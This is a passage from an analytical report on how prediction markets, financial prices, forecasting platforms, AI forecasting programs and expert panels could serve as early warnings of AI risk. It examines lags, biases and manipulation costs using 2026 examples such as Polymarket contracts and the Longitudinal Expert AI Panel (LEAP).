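What a price means depends on the contract's exact wording. A contract on Accrue about an agreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon counts a wider government agreement that gives defence staff access to Anthropic's models, but not Anthropic's inclusion on a list of approved suppliers. Under the rules in Struct's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?*, a restoration counts even if it excludes customers of some nationalities. A headline with the word "deal" or "restored" could therefore suggest the wrong outcome.

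Anthropic's plan to sell shares is another example. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reported that traders saw little chance of an announcement before 1 November, while a separate contract with a year-end deadline stood at 75% on 19 October. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October. The near-zero price means either that traders thought a filing by then was very unlikely, or that they understood a filing would not count as an announcement under the contract's rules.

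If traders in a contract on a preventable harm expect officials to see a high price and step in, the price will reflect the danger that remains after that intervention. It may then stay low even though the danger without intervention is high. Contracts also can't usefully price a catastrophe that no one would survive, because no one could collect the winnings.

### Forty per cent on an Anthropic pause

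On 10 October 2026, Polymarket advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) noted that people had considered this a fringe scenario only months earlier, and told investors in AI infrastructure that the figure was too high to ignore. The article didn't report how much money had been traded, so its readers couldn't judge how easily one person might have produced the 40%. It also left out the contract's definition of a pause, which readers needed to know what event the 40% referred to.

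An event to compare it with came seven weeks later, on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

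This would not count as a pause in AI training if the contract required all training to stop, but it probably would if the contract covered any delay to a major training run. Either way, the announcement came 30 days after the October deadline, so it could not have earned anything for someone who bought Yes, even if they were roughly right in expecting Anthropic to slow down for safety's sake.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that the market foresaw the delay, because the contract was about October and one later event can't show whether 40% was too high. The correction for distant deadlines adds little certainty because the result depends on the type of contract. Le's value of *b* for political contracts would lower 40% to about 32%, and the value for sport would lower it to about 38%.

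The deadline also affects how to read the price after 10 October. If a pause was equally likely on every remaining day, the correct price would fall as the days ran out:

price with *d* days left = 1 − 0.6^(*d*/21).

At a constant daily rate, the price would have fallen from 40% to 23% by about 21 October, halfway through the remaining three weeks, without any news. If it was still at 40% then, traders had become more worried. At the same rate, a 40% chance of a pause by 31 October implied a 71% chance by 30 November. If traders were instead waiting for a decision on one particular day, the price should have stayed near 40% until that day, and the chance by 30 November might have been hardly higher than the chance by 31 October.

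A set of contracts with the same wording and different deadlines can separate these cases, which a single contract can't do. Listing contracts on a pause by the end of October, November and December would be more useful to an early-warning system than putting three times as much money into the October contract.

### Shares, options and bonds

Financial markets are much deeper than prediction markets, but nobody designed their prices to measure AI risk. A share price depends on expected profits as well as on dangers, and news of a more capable model can raise both.

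Suppose an AI company will be worth $100 a share if all goes well and nothing after a catastrophe. Investors put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, so the share trades at 0.98 × 100 = $98. A new model then raises the value in the good case to $115 and the chance of catastrophe to 8%. The share price rises by 8%, to 0.92 × 115 = $105.80, even though the chance of catastrophe has quadrupled.

A fall in a company's value is just as ambiguous. When the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company's implied value on one market fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Astral Codex Ten attributes the recovery partly to Anthropic's good prospects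 on appeal. Even a lasting fall would have measured the threat to Anthropic's business, not whether its models had become more dangerous.

Options can isolate a risk better than shares because option prices reflect how likely investors think large movements are. Saiegh, in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, found that forecasts based on options on the S&P 500 share index consistently gave Trump better odds of winning than polls did, without overestimating his chances as prediction markets did. But an election has a fixed date and few possible outcomes, so analysts can link a change in option prices to one cause. An AI incident has neither. A single election also can't show which method gives the best probabilities.

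Bond yields, the annual returns that investors receive on bonds, could respond to AI in a more general way. In a standard economic model of saving, the long-run interest rate after inflation is roughly

*r* = *δ* + *h* + *γg*.

Here *δ* is people's impatience, *h* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless to them, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or if they expect not to survive, so both expectations push interest rates up. With *γ* at 1.5, an extra two points of annual growth would raise the rate by three points, as much as a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe would. A rise in yields could therefore mean that investors expect AI to go very well or very badly.

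*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, a fall means that investors expect less growth or think extreme outcomes, good or bad, are less likely. An alarm set to go off when yields rose would typically have been further from going off after these releases.

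That result covers two years and a limited number of releases, and other economic news also moves yields. Investors may have expected some of the models to be better than they were, in which case the change in yields correctly reflected their disappointment. Either way, a builder can't use a change in yields to measure danger without knowing what investors expected beforehand. A sharp move in shares or bonds after AI news is a reason to look for its cause, but it should not enter the forecast as a probability.

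### What insiders add and what they cost

Trading by insiders could remove the part of the delay that outside forecasters can't otherwise reduce. For Anthropic's August report, an employee who bought contracts in July would have moved the price months before METR's findings became public.

Insiders already appear to trade on Polymarket's military contracts. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that more than half of large bets on unlikely military and defence events succeeded. Each bet was at least $2,500 at a price of 35¢ or less, so at most about 35% should have succeeded if the prices were right. Professional traders and automated accounts then appeared to copy the likely insiders, which spreads the insiders' information faster.

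The study of 1.7 million accounts also looked for insiders and flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before a single event and became inactive afterwards, crypto.news reports. These accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but they were concentrated in too few events to explain the market's overall accuracy. An early-warning system therefore can't rely on insiders trading before any given event.

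Anyone watching the market can see the same signal, including people who would misuse it. A sudden rise in the price of a contract on a security breach at an AI company could reveal a weakness to attackers before the company has fixed it. Staff with money on a contract may also delay a disclosure or try to influence the decision they have bet on. A confidential reporting channel to the responsible officials would shorten the delay as much without these risks, but it would not inform the public.

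Copying insiders also makes manipulation cheaper, since anyone can open a new account and place one large bet. If there is no news in the invented market above and the true chance is still 20%, a manipulator who buys every offer below 40¢ pays $1,320 for contracts worth $800 on average. The false signal costs the manipulator about $520, plus any losses on further contracts they have to buy to hold the price up. It costs less if other traders mistake the manipulator for an insider and buy too.

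The best-known large trader of 2024, the "French whale", held about $42 million of bets on a Republican victory across four accounts, according to DL News, and at one point owned more than 20% of the Yes contracts on Trump. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) calls manipulation by such traders far-fetched, because selling a large position pushes the price back down, and argues that this trader made the market more accurate. He won almost $50 million, but one election can't show that his bets moved the price closer to the true probability.

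The argument also assumes that the trader wants to profit from the contract. Someone who wants to set off an official alarm, or prevent one, can accept losing money to do it. A contract that triggers government action therefore needs much more money in its market than one people follow only out of interest. Until an AI contract has that much, officials should look for the cause of a sudden price move and base any action on what they find.

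### Reading a market move

| Time since the move | What to check | How to use the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Do the contract's rules cover the event in the news? | If not, ignore the headline probability. |
| | Is the move larger than the spread, and how much money would reverse it? | Disregard a move within the spread. Treat one that a few thousand dollars could reverse as a tip to investigate. |
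| | Is there a public source for the news? | If there is none, contact the company or evaluator concerned, and consider both an insider and a manipulator. |
| First day | Has the price on another exchange, or for another deadline, moved too? | Agreement makes a single large trader less likely as the cause, unless traders are copying one price from the other. |
| | Did the price hold after the first large buyer stopped? | If it fell back with no further news, give the first move little weight. |
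| | What do forecasters who have not seen the price say? | Use their estimate to judge whether the market has moved too little or too much. |
| First week | How much of any later fall is due to the approaching deadline? | Subtract the expected fall before calling it a reversal. |
| | Has the news been confirmed, corrected or explained? | Revise the forecast on the evidence itself, and give the price less weight. |
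| | What were the price, spread and amount traded before the shock, an hour later and a day later? | Record them, so that an audit can estimate the market's updating coefficient once enough shocks have accumulated. |

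## Forecasting crowds and AI forecasters

In a prediction market, one well-informed trader with enough money can move the price, but the published number on a forecasting platform changes only when enough people come back and revise their forecasts. AI forecasters avoid this delay because software can rerun them whenever news arrives. However, their answers vary between runs, and some of their mistakes recur in every run.

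### How a platform turns many forecasts into one

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people give probabilities for future events, calculates its Community Prediction in four steps:

1. Keep only each person's latest forecast.
2. Number these forecasts from 1, the oldest, to *N*, the newest.
3. Give forecast number *n* a weight of e^√*n*.
4. Take the weighted median, which is the value with half of the total weight on either side.

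With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth. With *N* forecasters, roughly √*N* new forecasts can change the result substantially. For a popular AI question with 298 forecasters, that is about 17 new forecasts, which may take a few days to arrive.

Suppose that 100 people all put the chance of a serious AI incident at 10%. News then arrives that justifies 50%, and 20 of them update their forecasts to 50%. Those 20 now hold 69% of the weight. The last column of the table shows a case where five people instead misread a headline and say 90%, although nothing has changed.

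| Method | 20 people return and say 50% | 5 people return and say 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 10% | 10% |
| Plain mean | 18% | 14% |
| Recency-weighted mean | 38% | 30% |
| Recency-weighted median | 50% | 10% |

After the real news, the updating coefficient is 0.2 for the plain mean and 0.69 for the recency-weighted mean. The plain median won't move until half the crowd has returned. The recency-weighted median has moved all the way, but in a single jump, from 10% when 12 people had returned to 50% with the thirteenth. The change is smoother in a real crowd because opinions are more spread out.

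After the false report, the five hasty people have about a quarter of the weight, which raises the recency-weighted mean to 30% and triggers an alarm set at 25%. If ten others then check the story and enter 10% again, the mean only falls to about 22%. The weighted median stays at 10% throughout, but it would have risen to 90% if 13 people had been hasty.

The right answer in the first case depends on why the other 80 people didn't return. If they haven't heard the news, the 20 who returned are the only informed forecasters, and 50% is the best estimate. If all 80 read the news and thought it unimportant, the crowd's view is closer to 18%. None of the four methods distinguishes between these cases. Metaculus lets people reaffirm a forecast by entering the same value again, but someone who thinks a story is unimportant has little reason to do so.

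A builder who runs their own panel can avoid this by asking a random sample of members to answer within a day of the news, whatever they think of it. If individual answers typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points, the mean of 16 answers has a typical error of 5 points. That is accurate enough to distinguish 10% from 50%, if most of the sample replies.

By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner updates or reaffirms it. That is less than three days for a four-week question, 36 days for a one-year question, and six months for a five-year question. If the 80 old forecasts in the example were spread evenly over the 36 days before the news, about two would expire each day. After 18 days, the plain mean would have risen only from 18% to 23%, and the plain median would take about four weeks to reach 50%. Automatic expiry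 therefore does little to speed up a warning on a long-running question. Short questions that the platform reopens every few weeks would keep the crowd's forecasts much more up to date.

Hassoun (2025) observed that Metaculus forecasts, and the rate at which new ones arrive, change smoothly at some times and sharply at others because news arrives that way. Recency weighting can therefore draw on many new forecasts after prominent news. Weighting by skill seems to matter less. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast from a model that weighted each user and corrected their biases. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

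### Why accurate forecasters take small steps

Good forecasters are often advised to revise frequently and a little at a time. The main evidence for this advice comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of the project's forecasters who had each revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions were about world politics and typically stayed open for 81 days. The forecasters worked alone, without seeing one another's forecasts.

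The researchers measured three updating habits: how often someone revised a forecast, how large the average revision was, and how often someone re-entered the same number. They split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured the habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. This prevents a lucky run on a few questions from making a habit look good.

The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 points at a time. Their predicted Brier score was 0.36. This scale is double the one defined earlier, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.50. The table shows how this predicted score changes when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average.

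| Habit | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Forecasters who revised often and forecasters who revised in small steps were both more accurate, but for different reasons. Those who took small steps made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. By the last third of the time a question was open, step size no longer predicted accuracy. Those who revised often started no better than anyone else but finished much better. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links. Frequent revision is therefore the more useful habit for an early-warning forecast, because a good first forecast is little help once the facts change.

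Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether smaller steps would have helped the people who took large ones. They recalculated every forecast with each revision made up to 30% smaller or larger, then scored the final forecast. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while revisions 20–30% larger improved them by 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Telling forecasters to take small steps would therefore have done harm, and the paper warns against reading its results as such advice.

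The same forecasts, however, moved too much on average by the excess-movement test, and only people who took small steps came close to the right amount. Both results can be true, because careless back-and-forth revisions add movement even if the final forecast stops short of where it should be. Most of the questions were also about whether something would happen by a deadline, and it usually didn't. On such questions, a larger step towards zero nearly always improves the final score.

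*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the Community Prediction was less accurate on questions where it had moved more, which seems to suggest the opposite. But this finding compares different questions rather than different people. A question that opens at 50% should produce more movement than one that opens at 5%, and is also harder to get right.

### When one large step is right

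The tournament's advice applies to shocks only if small steps are also associated with accuracy on questions where something changed. Atanasov and colleagues split the questions into two groups. In the first group, 73% of the total, the question had a deadline and the status quo held. Small steps clearly predicted accuracy there. On the rest, the relationship was about a third as strong and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 165 people had answered enough of these remaining questions to be included, so the second analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

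The paper concludes from this split that its results would hold even if more questions had ended in change. That seems too confident, given that the relationship might be zero. Elsewhere it cautions that its findings may not apply where large shifts are common, such as in sport or drug trials, where a single event can settle a great deal. News about AI capabilities resembles news from a drug trial, in that little may happen for weeks before one measurement changes the outlook. A forecaster who never moved more than 5 points a day would then delay the alarm, like the slow forecaster described earlier.

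Forecasters whose average revision is small can still make a large one when it is needed. Someone who makes nine revisions of 2 points and one of 40 has an average revision of 5.8 points, well below the 11 points that superforecasters averaged in the tournament. A sensible forecaster checks often, changes little when the news is weak, and makes the full revision when it is strong, which requires judging correctly how strong the news is.

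### Weak rumours and strong evidence

People make that judgement badly in a predictable way. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, weak clues moved people too much and strong clues too little. A computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and showed each participant one card. Participants knew how many cards of each suit both decks contained, so they could have worked out the exact probability. The 500 participants saw clues of 16 strengths, from almost worthless to nearly conclusive.

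The usual measure of a clue's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the clue is if one possibility is true as if the other is. With *S* as the natural logarithm of that ratio, the answers fitted the formula

perceived strength = 0.88 × *S*^0.76.

The table applies the formula to a forecaster who starts at 10%. It assumes that the weak reports are independent and arrive one at a time.

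| Evidence | Correct forecast | Forecast with the measured bias |
|---|---|---|
| One weak report (likelihood ratio 1.1) | 11% | 11% |
| Ten weak reports, all pointing to danger | 22% | 33% |
| One strong report (likelihood ratio 20) | 69% | 46% |

Ten rumours would falsely set off an alarm at 30%, but an alarm at 50% would miss the strong report. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because raising it to screen out rumours also means missing more real shocks.

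The table extrapolates from a formula that the researchers fitted to participants who started at 50% and had no history with the question. In another part of the experiment, participants who saw three clues at once gave too little weight to how many clues there were. Ten rumours in a single weekly digest might therefore move people less than ten rumours spread over a week. Participants made smaller errors as they gained experience, and those who scored well on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions, so practised forecasters may be less biased than the table implies.

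A team can reduce the problem by separating the two judgements. One member estimates the likelihood ratio of the news before anyone looks at the current forecast, and the team then multiplies the current odds by that ratio. A forecast of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. News that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The team can save weak items for a weekly meeting and meet at once only for strong ones. The estimates also give auditors a dated record of how strong the team thought the news was.

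The bias affects spending too. When participants could pay for clues, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. An early-warning team would make the same mistake if it paid people to follow every rumour about a new model but had no budget to test the model itself.

### Small teams that watch for emergencies

A large crowd updates its forecasts when members happen to log in, while a small standing team can assign someone to do it. Sentinel, founded by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, tries to spot large catastrophes weeks or months ahead. Software continuously searches the news for chosen keywords, a language model rates each item's urgency, and the system emails the forecasters about the most urgent items. A different forecaster leads the team each week. Sentinel says it now goes through millions of news items a week this way before its forecasters give their probabilities.

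The team publishes a roundup every week, which adds an average of three and a half days to the lag, and at most seven, if events are equally likely on any day. A quarterly panel adds an average of 45 days. The urgent emails can alert the forecasters sooner, but readers of the roundup still have to wait unless the team publishes a special edition.

The roundup of 20 April 2026, for example, came after officials and banks had been discussing the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model. In it, Sempere (2026) reported that the team estimated a 14% chance of a cyberattack causing more than $15 billion of damage within a year. Individual forecasts ranged from 5% to 25%. The forecasters cited three email worms of the early 2000s as examples of attacks on that scale.

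The spread of the team's forecasts matters as much as its combined forecast of 14%. The most worried member's forecast would trigger an alarm set at 20%, but the team's would not. The choice of average can also change the result. Each forecaster estimated the level of damage that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and Sempere gave a combined figure of $78 billion and a median of $100 billion for these estimates. A team should choose its averaging rule in advance, so that nobody can pick one after seeing which side of the threshold the result falls on.

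A single forecast of 14% doesn't show how far the news about Mythos moved the team unless readers can compare it with the team's answer to the same question a few weeks before. Questions written to fit the week's news are interesting, but they have no earlier answer for comparison. A team that wants to let outsiders check its reactions should also answer a few standing questions every week.

Sentinel's record so far is short. Early in 2026, it gave a 38% chance of a US strike on Iran by 8 March and 66% by the end of the month. The war was under way by Sentinel's roundup for the tenth week of the year. Two forecasts about one event are weak evidence of a team's accuracy, even though the higher figure looks good, and Sentinel doesn't appear to have published an overall score for its forecasts.

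In an earlier case, Sentinel's forecasters had warning of Iran's attack on Israel both a week and a day before it happened. Sentinel's emergency response team, which had grown to nine people, met during and after the attack but took no action. Before Sempere founded Sentinel, he and a colleague expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead and made around $19,000 on prediction markets, but were disappointed not to have helped more people leave. By November 2025, Sentinel was rethinking its reserve team and seeking $130,000 to build an alert system and run it for a year. A builder who copies the forecasting routine should decide at the same time who will receive the forecasts and what they will do in response.

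### How AI forecasters work

An AI forecaster typically searches for recent news, checks how often similar events have happened, and asks a language model to reason its way to a probability. It does this several times, sometimes with different models, and takes the mean or median. Many programs then apply a statistical correction based on their past errors. Some also keep the result within limits, such as 3% and 97%, so that one misreading can't ruin their score. These limits are harmless in a tournament but dangerous in a warning system for rare harms, because they would hide a rise from 0.3% to 3%.

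Most of this can run in minutes, so a program could revise its forecast after every news item. The risk is that it will then report random error as a real change. Suppose the right probability stays at 10%, an alarm sounds at 25%, and each run has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. About one run in 160 would cross the threshold by chance, so a program that runs once an hour would give a false alarm about once a week.

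If the program instead averages nine runs each time, the random error falls to 2 points and such false alarms almost disappear. Averaging also makes changes easier to interpret. When nothing has happened, two single runs typically differ by 8.5 points (6 × √2), so an 8-point rise could easily be noise, but averages of nine runs typically differ by only 2.8 points, so the same rise deserves attention.

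The 6 points are invented, so a builder should measure the real figure by running each question 20 times on the same set of articles. How much the runs disagree depends partly on how the program searches. In Berman's *One Shot Is Not Enough*, forecasts diverged enough to need a supervising model in 21% of cases when the program searched once, but in only 6% when it could search repeatedly. Some of what looks like noise in the model's judgement therefore comes from differences in what each run read.

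Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. If each run has its own random error *s* and they all have a common error *c*, the typical error of the average of *m* runs is

√(*c*² + *s*²/*m*).

If *s* is 6 points and *c* is 8, a single run has a typical error of 10 points. Nine runs reduce this to 8.2, and a thousand would reduce it only to 8.

AI forecasts can share errors for several reasons. Runs of one model have the same training and the same data cutoff, and different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Builders of tournament bots report that their programs sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and answer with near certainty. Runs that use the same news service also read the same false reports. If a false report appears at noon, the forecasts from nine runs at 12:05 will all rise, and their close agreement will make the mistake look reliable.

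A constant error shared by all runs does less harm to an alarm that responds to changes, because the error is present both before and after the news. A false report does more harm because it appears suddenly and looks exactly like a shock. A second news source might help with false reports, as might a rule that at least one run must find the original document, but more runs won't. Using models from different companies should reduce the errors that come from training. The forecasting company Mantic found that its best combination in testing used four different models, one of which it had trained further.

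The cost of rerunning AI forecasters is manageable if a cheaper program filters the news first. The best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament spent about $1.40 on each question. Hourly reruns at that price would cost about $12,000 a year for one question and $600,000 for fifty. Rerunning only when the filter flags something relevant, say three times a day, would reduce the cost to about $1,500 a year per question.

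### How accurate AI forecasters are

In ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. If the superforecasters' probabilities were exactly right, the model's were typically about 14 percentage points away from them (the square root of 0.02). The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

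A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that the test compares one model with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. The objection is fair if the question is whether a person or a model forecasts better. The comparison may still be useful to a builder choosing between a panel and a program, but the builder should average the program's forecasts too.

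Metaculus's paid forecasters beat teams of the best bots in all four of its quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. They won by 9 to 20 points on a scale where zero is a tie, though one of the four results could have been chance. In May 2026 they still led every individual bot. Bots do better against ordinary participants. A bot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 in the site's spring 2026 cup, but much of its advantage came from answering more questions than most people did. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions.

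These results are already old for AI. A linear extrapolation of the ForecastBench trend had models matching superforecasters in about November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The same method applied to Metaculus had simple bots passing its paid forecasters in June 2027. Newer models may have closed the gap on some kinds of question. Claims that models had already done so in 2025 relied mostly on questions whose answers were known by the time of the test. The AIA Forecaster, for instance, scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on past questions, but its live test covered only 64 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market prices it was compared with.

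ForecastBench generates half of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Few resemble a question about a sudden AI incident, so a good score on the benchmark is weak evidence of good judgement in an emergency.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts on political questions from three AI systems, experts and the Metaculus crowd. Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, and FutureSearch and Preseen made theirs in July. The experts had until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. If important news had broken on 1 July, Mantic's forecasts would have missed it, while all the others could have included it. Anyone who ignored the dates would then mistake the effect of eight weeks of news for a difference in skill. A careful auditor can avoid this mistake because Bright Line Watch gives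 every date and still shows settled and cancelled questions. The page doesn't yet score the forecasts.

### Whether AI forecasters react in time

No study appears to have measured how quickly or fully AI forecasters revise their probabilities after a shock. Software can rerun a model within minutes, so the first revision can come quickly, but it may still be too small.

In the test by He and colleagues described earlier, language models often became more confident in their initial views as they reasoned. A model that sees its own earlier forecast of 10% before it reads the news may therefore stay too close to 10%. Leaving out the earlier forecast avoids this but removes a check on random jumps. A builder could run the model both ways and compare the results. Telling the model to reason in a Bayesian way doesn't seem to solve the problem, since such prompts did worse than others in two small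 series of trials at Metaculus.

Replaying an old shock can fairly measure how quickly an AI forecaster reacts to news only if the model's training data end before the shock. Telling a model to ignore what it learned about the event doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* reports that models given this instruction had Brier scores that differed by 52% from those of models that hadn't learned the outcome. The replay also needs to show the model only articles that were available at each hour. Ordinary web search can break this restriction because pages with old dates sometimes contain later information.

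A builder can learn more from a live record. The program should save its forecasts on a fixed set of questions every few hours, together with the articles it read, so that an auditor can calculate its updating coefficient after a shock. Two tests don't require a shock. In one, the builder gives the program a dramatic article that is irrelevant to the question, which should not change the forecast. In the other, the builder gives it one real report and then nine rewritten versions. The forecast should move only after the first report, and if it climbs with each copy, the program is treating the copies as new evidence.

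## Expert panels and surveys

An expert panel's published forecast can fail to reflect recent news because nobody has surveyed the experts since the news broke, or because they have responded but changed their forecasts too little. More frequent surveys reduce the delay, but they don't address experts' reluctance to revise their forecasts.

### What the calendar costs

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too. Each monthly wave covers different topics, so the panel may not return to a question for a long time. Wave 8, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1, after a gap of nine months. The institute published the results on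 2 June.

If a shock is equally likely on any day between two such surveys, and replies arrive evenly while the survey is open, the average delay is as follows:

| Step | Average days |
|---|---|
| Waiting until experts answer the question again | 137 |
| From an expert's answer to the close of the survey | 11 |
| Analysis and publication | 22 |

The total delay is 170 days. If models' time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would become almost three times as long before anyone read the new forecast. Cutting the analysis to a week would save 15 days, while repeating the question every three months would save about 91.

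An older series of surveys had much longer gaps. In 2016 and again in the summer of 2022, the research project AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. When the project asked again in October 2023, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier. ChatGPT had come out in between, but so had much else, and without a survey during those 15 months, nobody can tell when the researchers changed their minds. Different people also answered each time. The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the year did. The 2023 respondents gave 2116 when asked about the full automation of all human occupations becoming possible.

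### What nine months of news changed

The question that LEAP repeated asks how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average answers of people who took part both times:

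| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025, but now most often choose "century" too. They moved almost twice as far as the experts and halved the gap between the two groups, so they may have been catching up with a view experts already held. Nobody can check which group is right until 2040.

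Of the people who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more. Those who stayed within one level may still have reacted to the news, because one level is five times the experts' average change. The larger rises and falls mostly offset each other. If each was 1.5 levels, together they would have raised the average by only 0.06 levels, and smaller revisions would account for most of the rise.

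In Wave 8, the median forecast for the year-end time horizon was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. While the survey was still open, METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, 3 hours 6 minutes, passed the public's median and came close to the experts'.

Going from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling every 7.1 months, almost exactly the long-run pace. Faster estimates were already public. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which would have given 5.5 to 6.4 hours. The typical LEAP expert seems to have kept to the old trend even before the Mythos result came out. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, which, starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, needs a doubling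 only about every three years. (Medians for two questions can come from different people, so perhaps nobody held both views.)

In April, the 80% horizon was about an eighth as long as the 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, and the work week that Faisal reported in November is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the best 80% horizon is now about five hours. This estimate is rough, particularly because METR has changed its tasks, but it is well above all three medians.

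### How to measure the experts' reluctance

A panel can miss a result without being slow to update. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One commenter noted that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and much of the surprise could be luck. But the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. This suggests that their forecasts are consistently too low, which needs a different correction from slow updating.

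Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a regression that can separate these faults:

outcome − new forecast = *c* + *β* × (new forecast − old forecast).

The constant *c* measures any steady tendency to guess too low. The slope *β* measures how much of the remaining error one could have predicted from the panel's latest revision. If the average forecast used all the available information, *β* would be zero. A positive *β* means that when the panel raises its forecast, the outcome tends to be even higher than the new forecast.

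In the running example, a panel goes from 10% to 18% when the news justifies 30%. Over many such cases, a revision of 8 points leaves an average error of 12 points, so *β* is 12/8 = 1.5. To convert this into an updating coefficient *λ*, note that the panel's revision is *λ* times the justified change and the error that remains is (1 − *λ*) times it. Their ratio is

*β* = (1 − *λ*)/*λ*, and therefore *λ* = 1/(1 + *β*) = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

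The other 0.6 is the degree of information rigidity, the share of the justified change that the panel's average leaves out.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of about 1.2 for professional forecasts of US inflation, which means a coefficient of 0.45 per quarter. Their earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), points to slower updating. After economic shocks, the average errors in three surveys took between six months and a year to halve. If errors shrink at a constant rate, the coefficient is only 0.16 to 0.29 per quarter.

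Even at 0.45, an alarm would sound late. A quarterly panel that should go from 10% to 30% would close 45% of the remaining gap in each survey, reaching 19% in the first survey after the news, 24% in the second and 27% in the third. An alarm set at 25% would therefore sound about seven and a half months after the news on average. By then, time horizons would have grown more than fourfold at the November pace. Surveying monthly would speed this up only if being asked makes experts reconsider. If they simply need time to take in the news, their forecasts would rise just as slowly, in smaller steps.

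AI experts may react more fully than this to a dramatic event. The 2015 paper found that rigidity was lower in recessions, when economic news matters more. Nobody has enough repeated AI forecasts to test whether AI experts respond similarly. The regression also needs outcomes, and LEAP's question about 2040 won't have one for 14 years.

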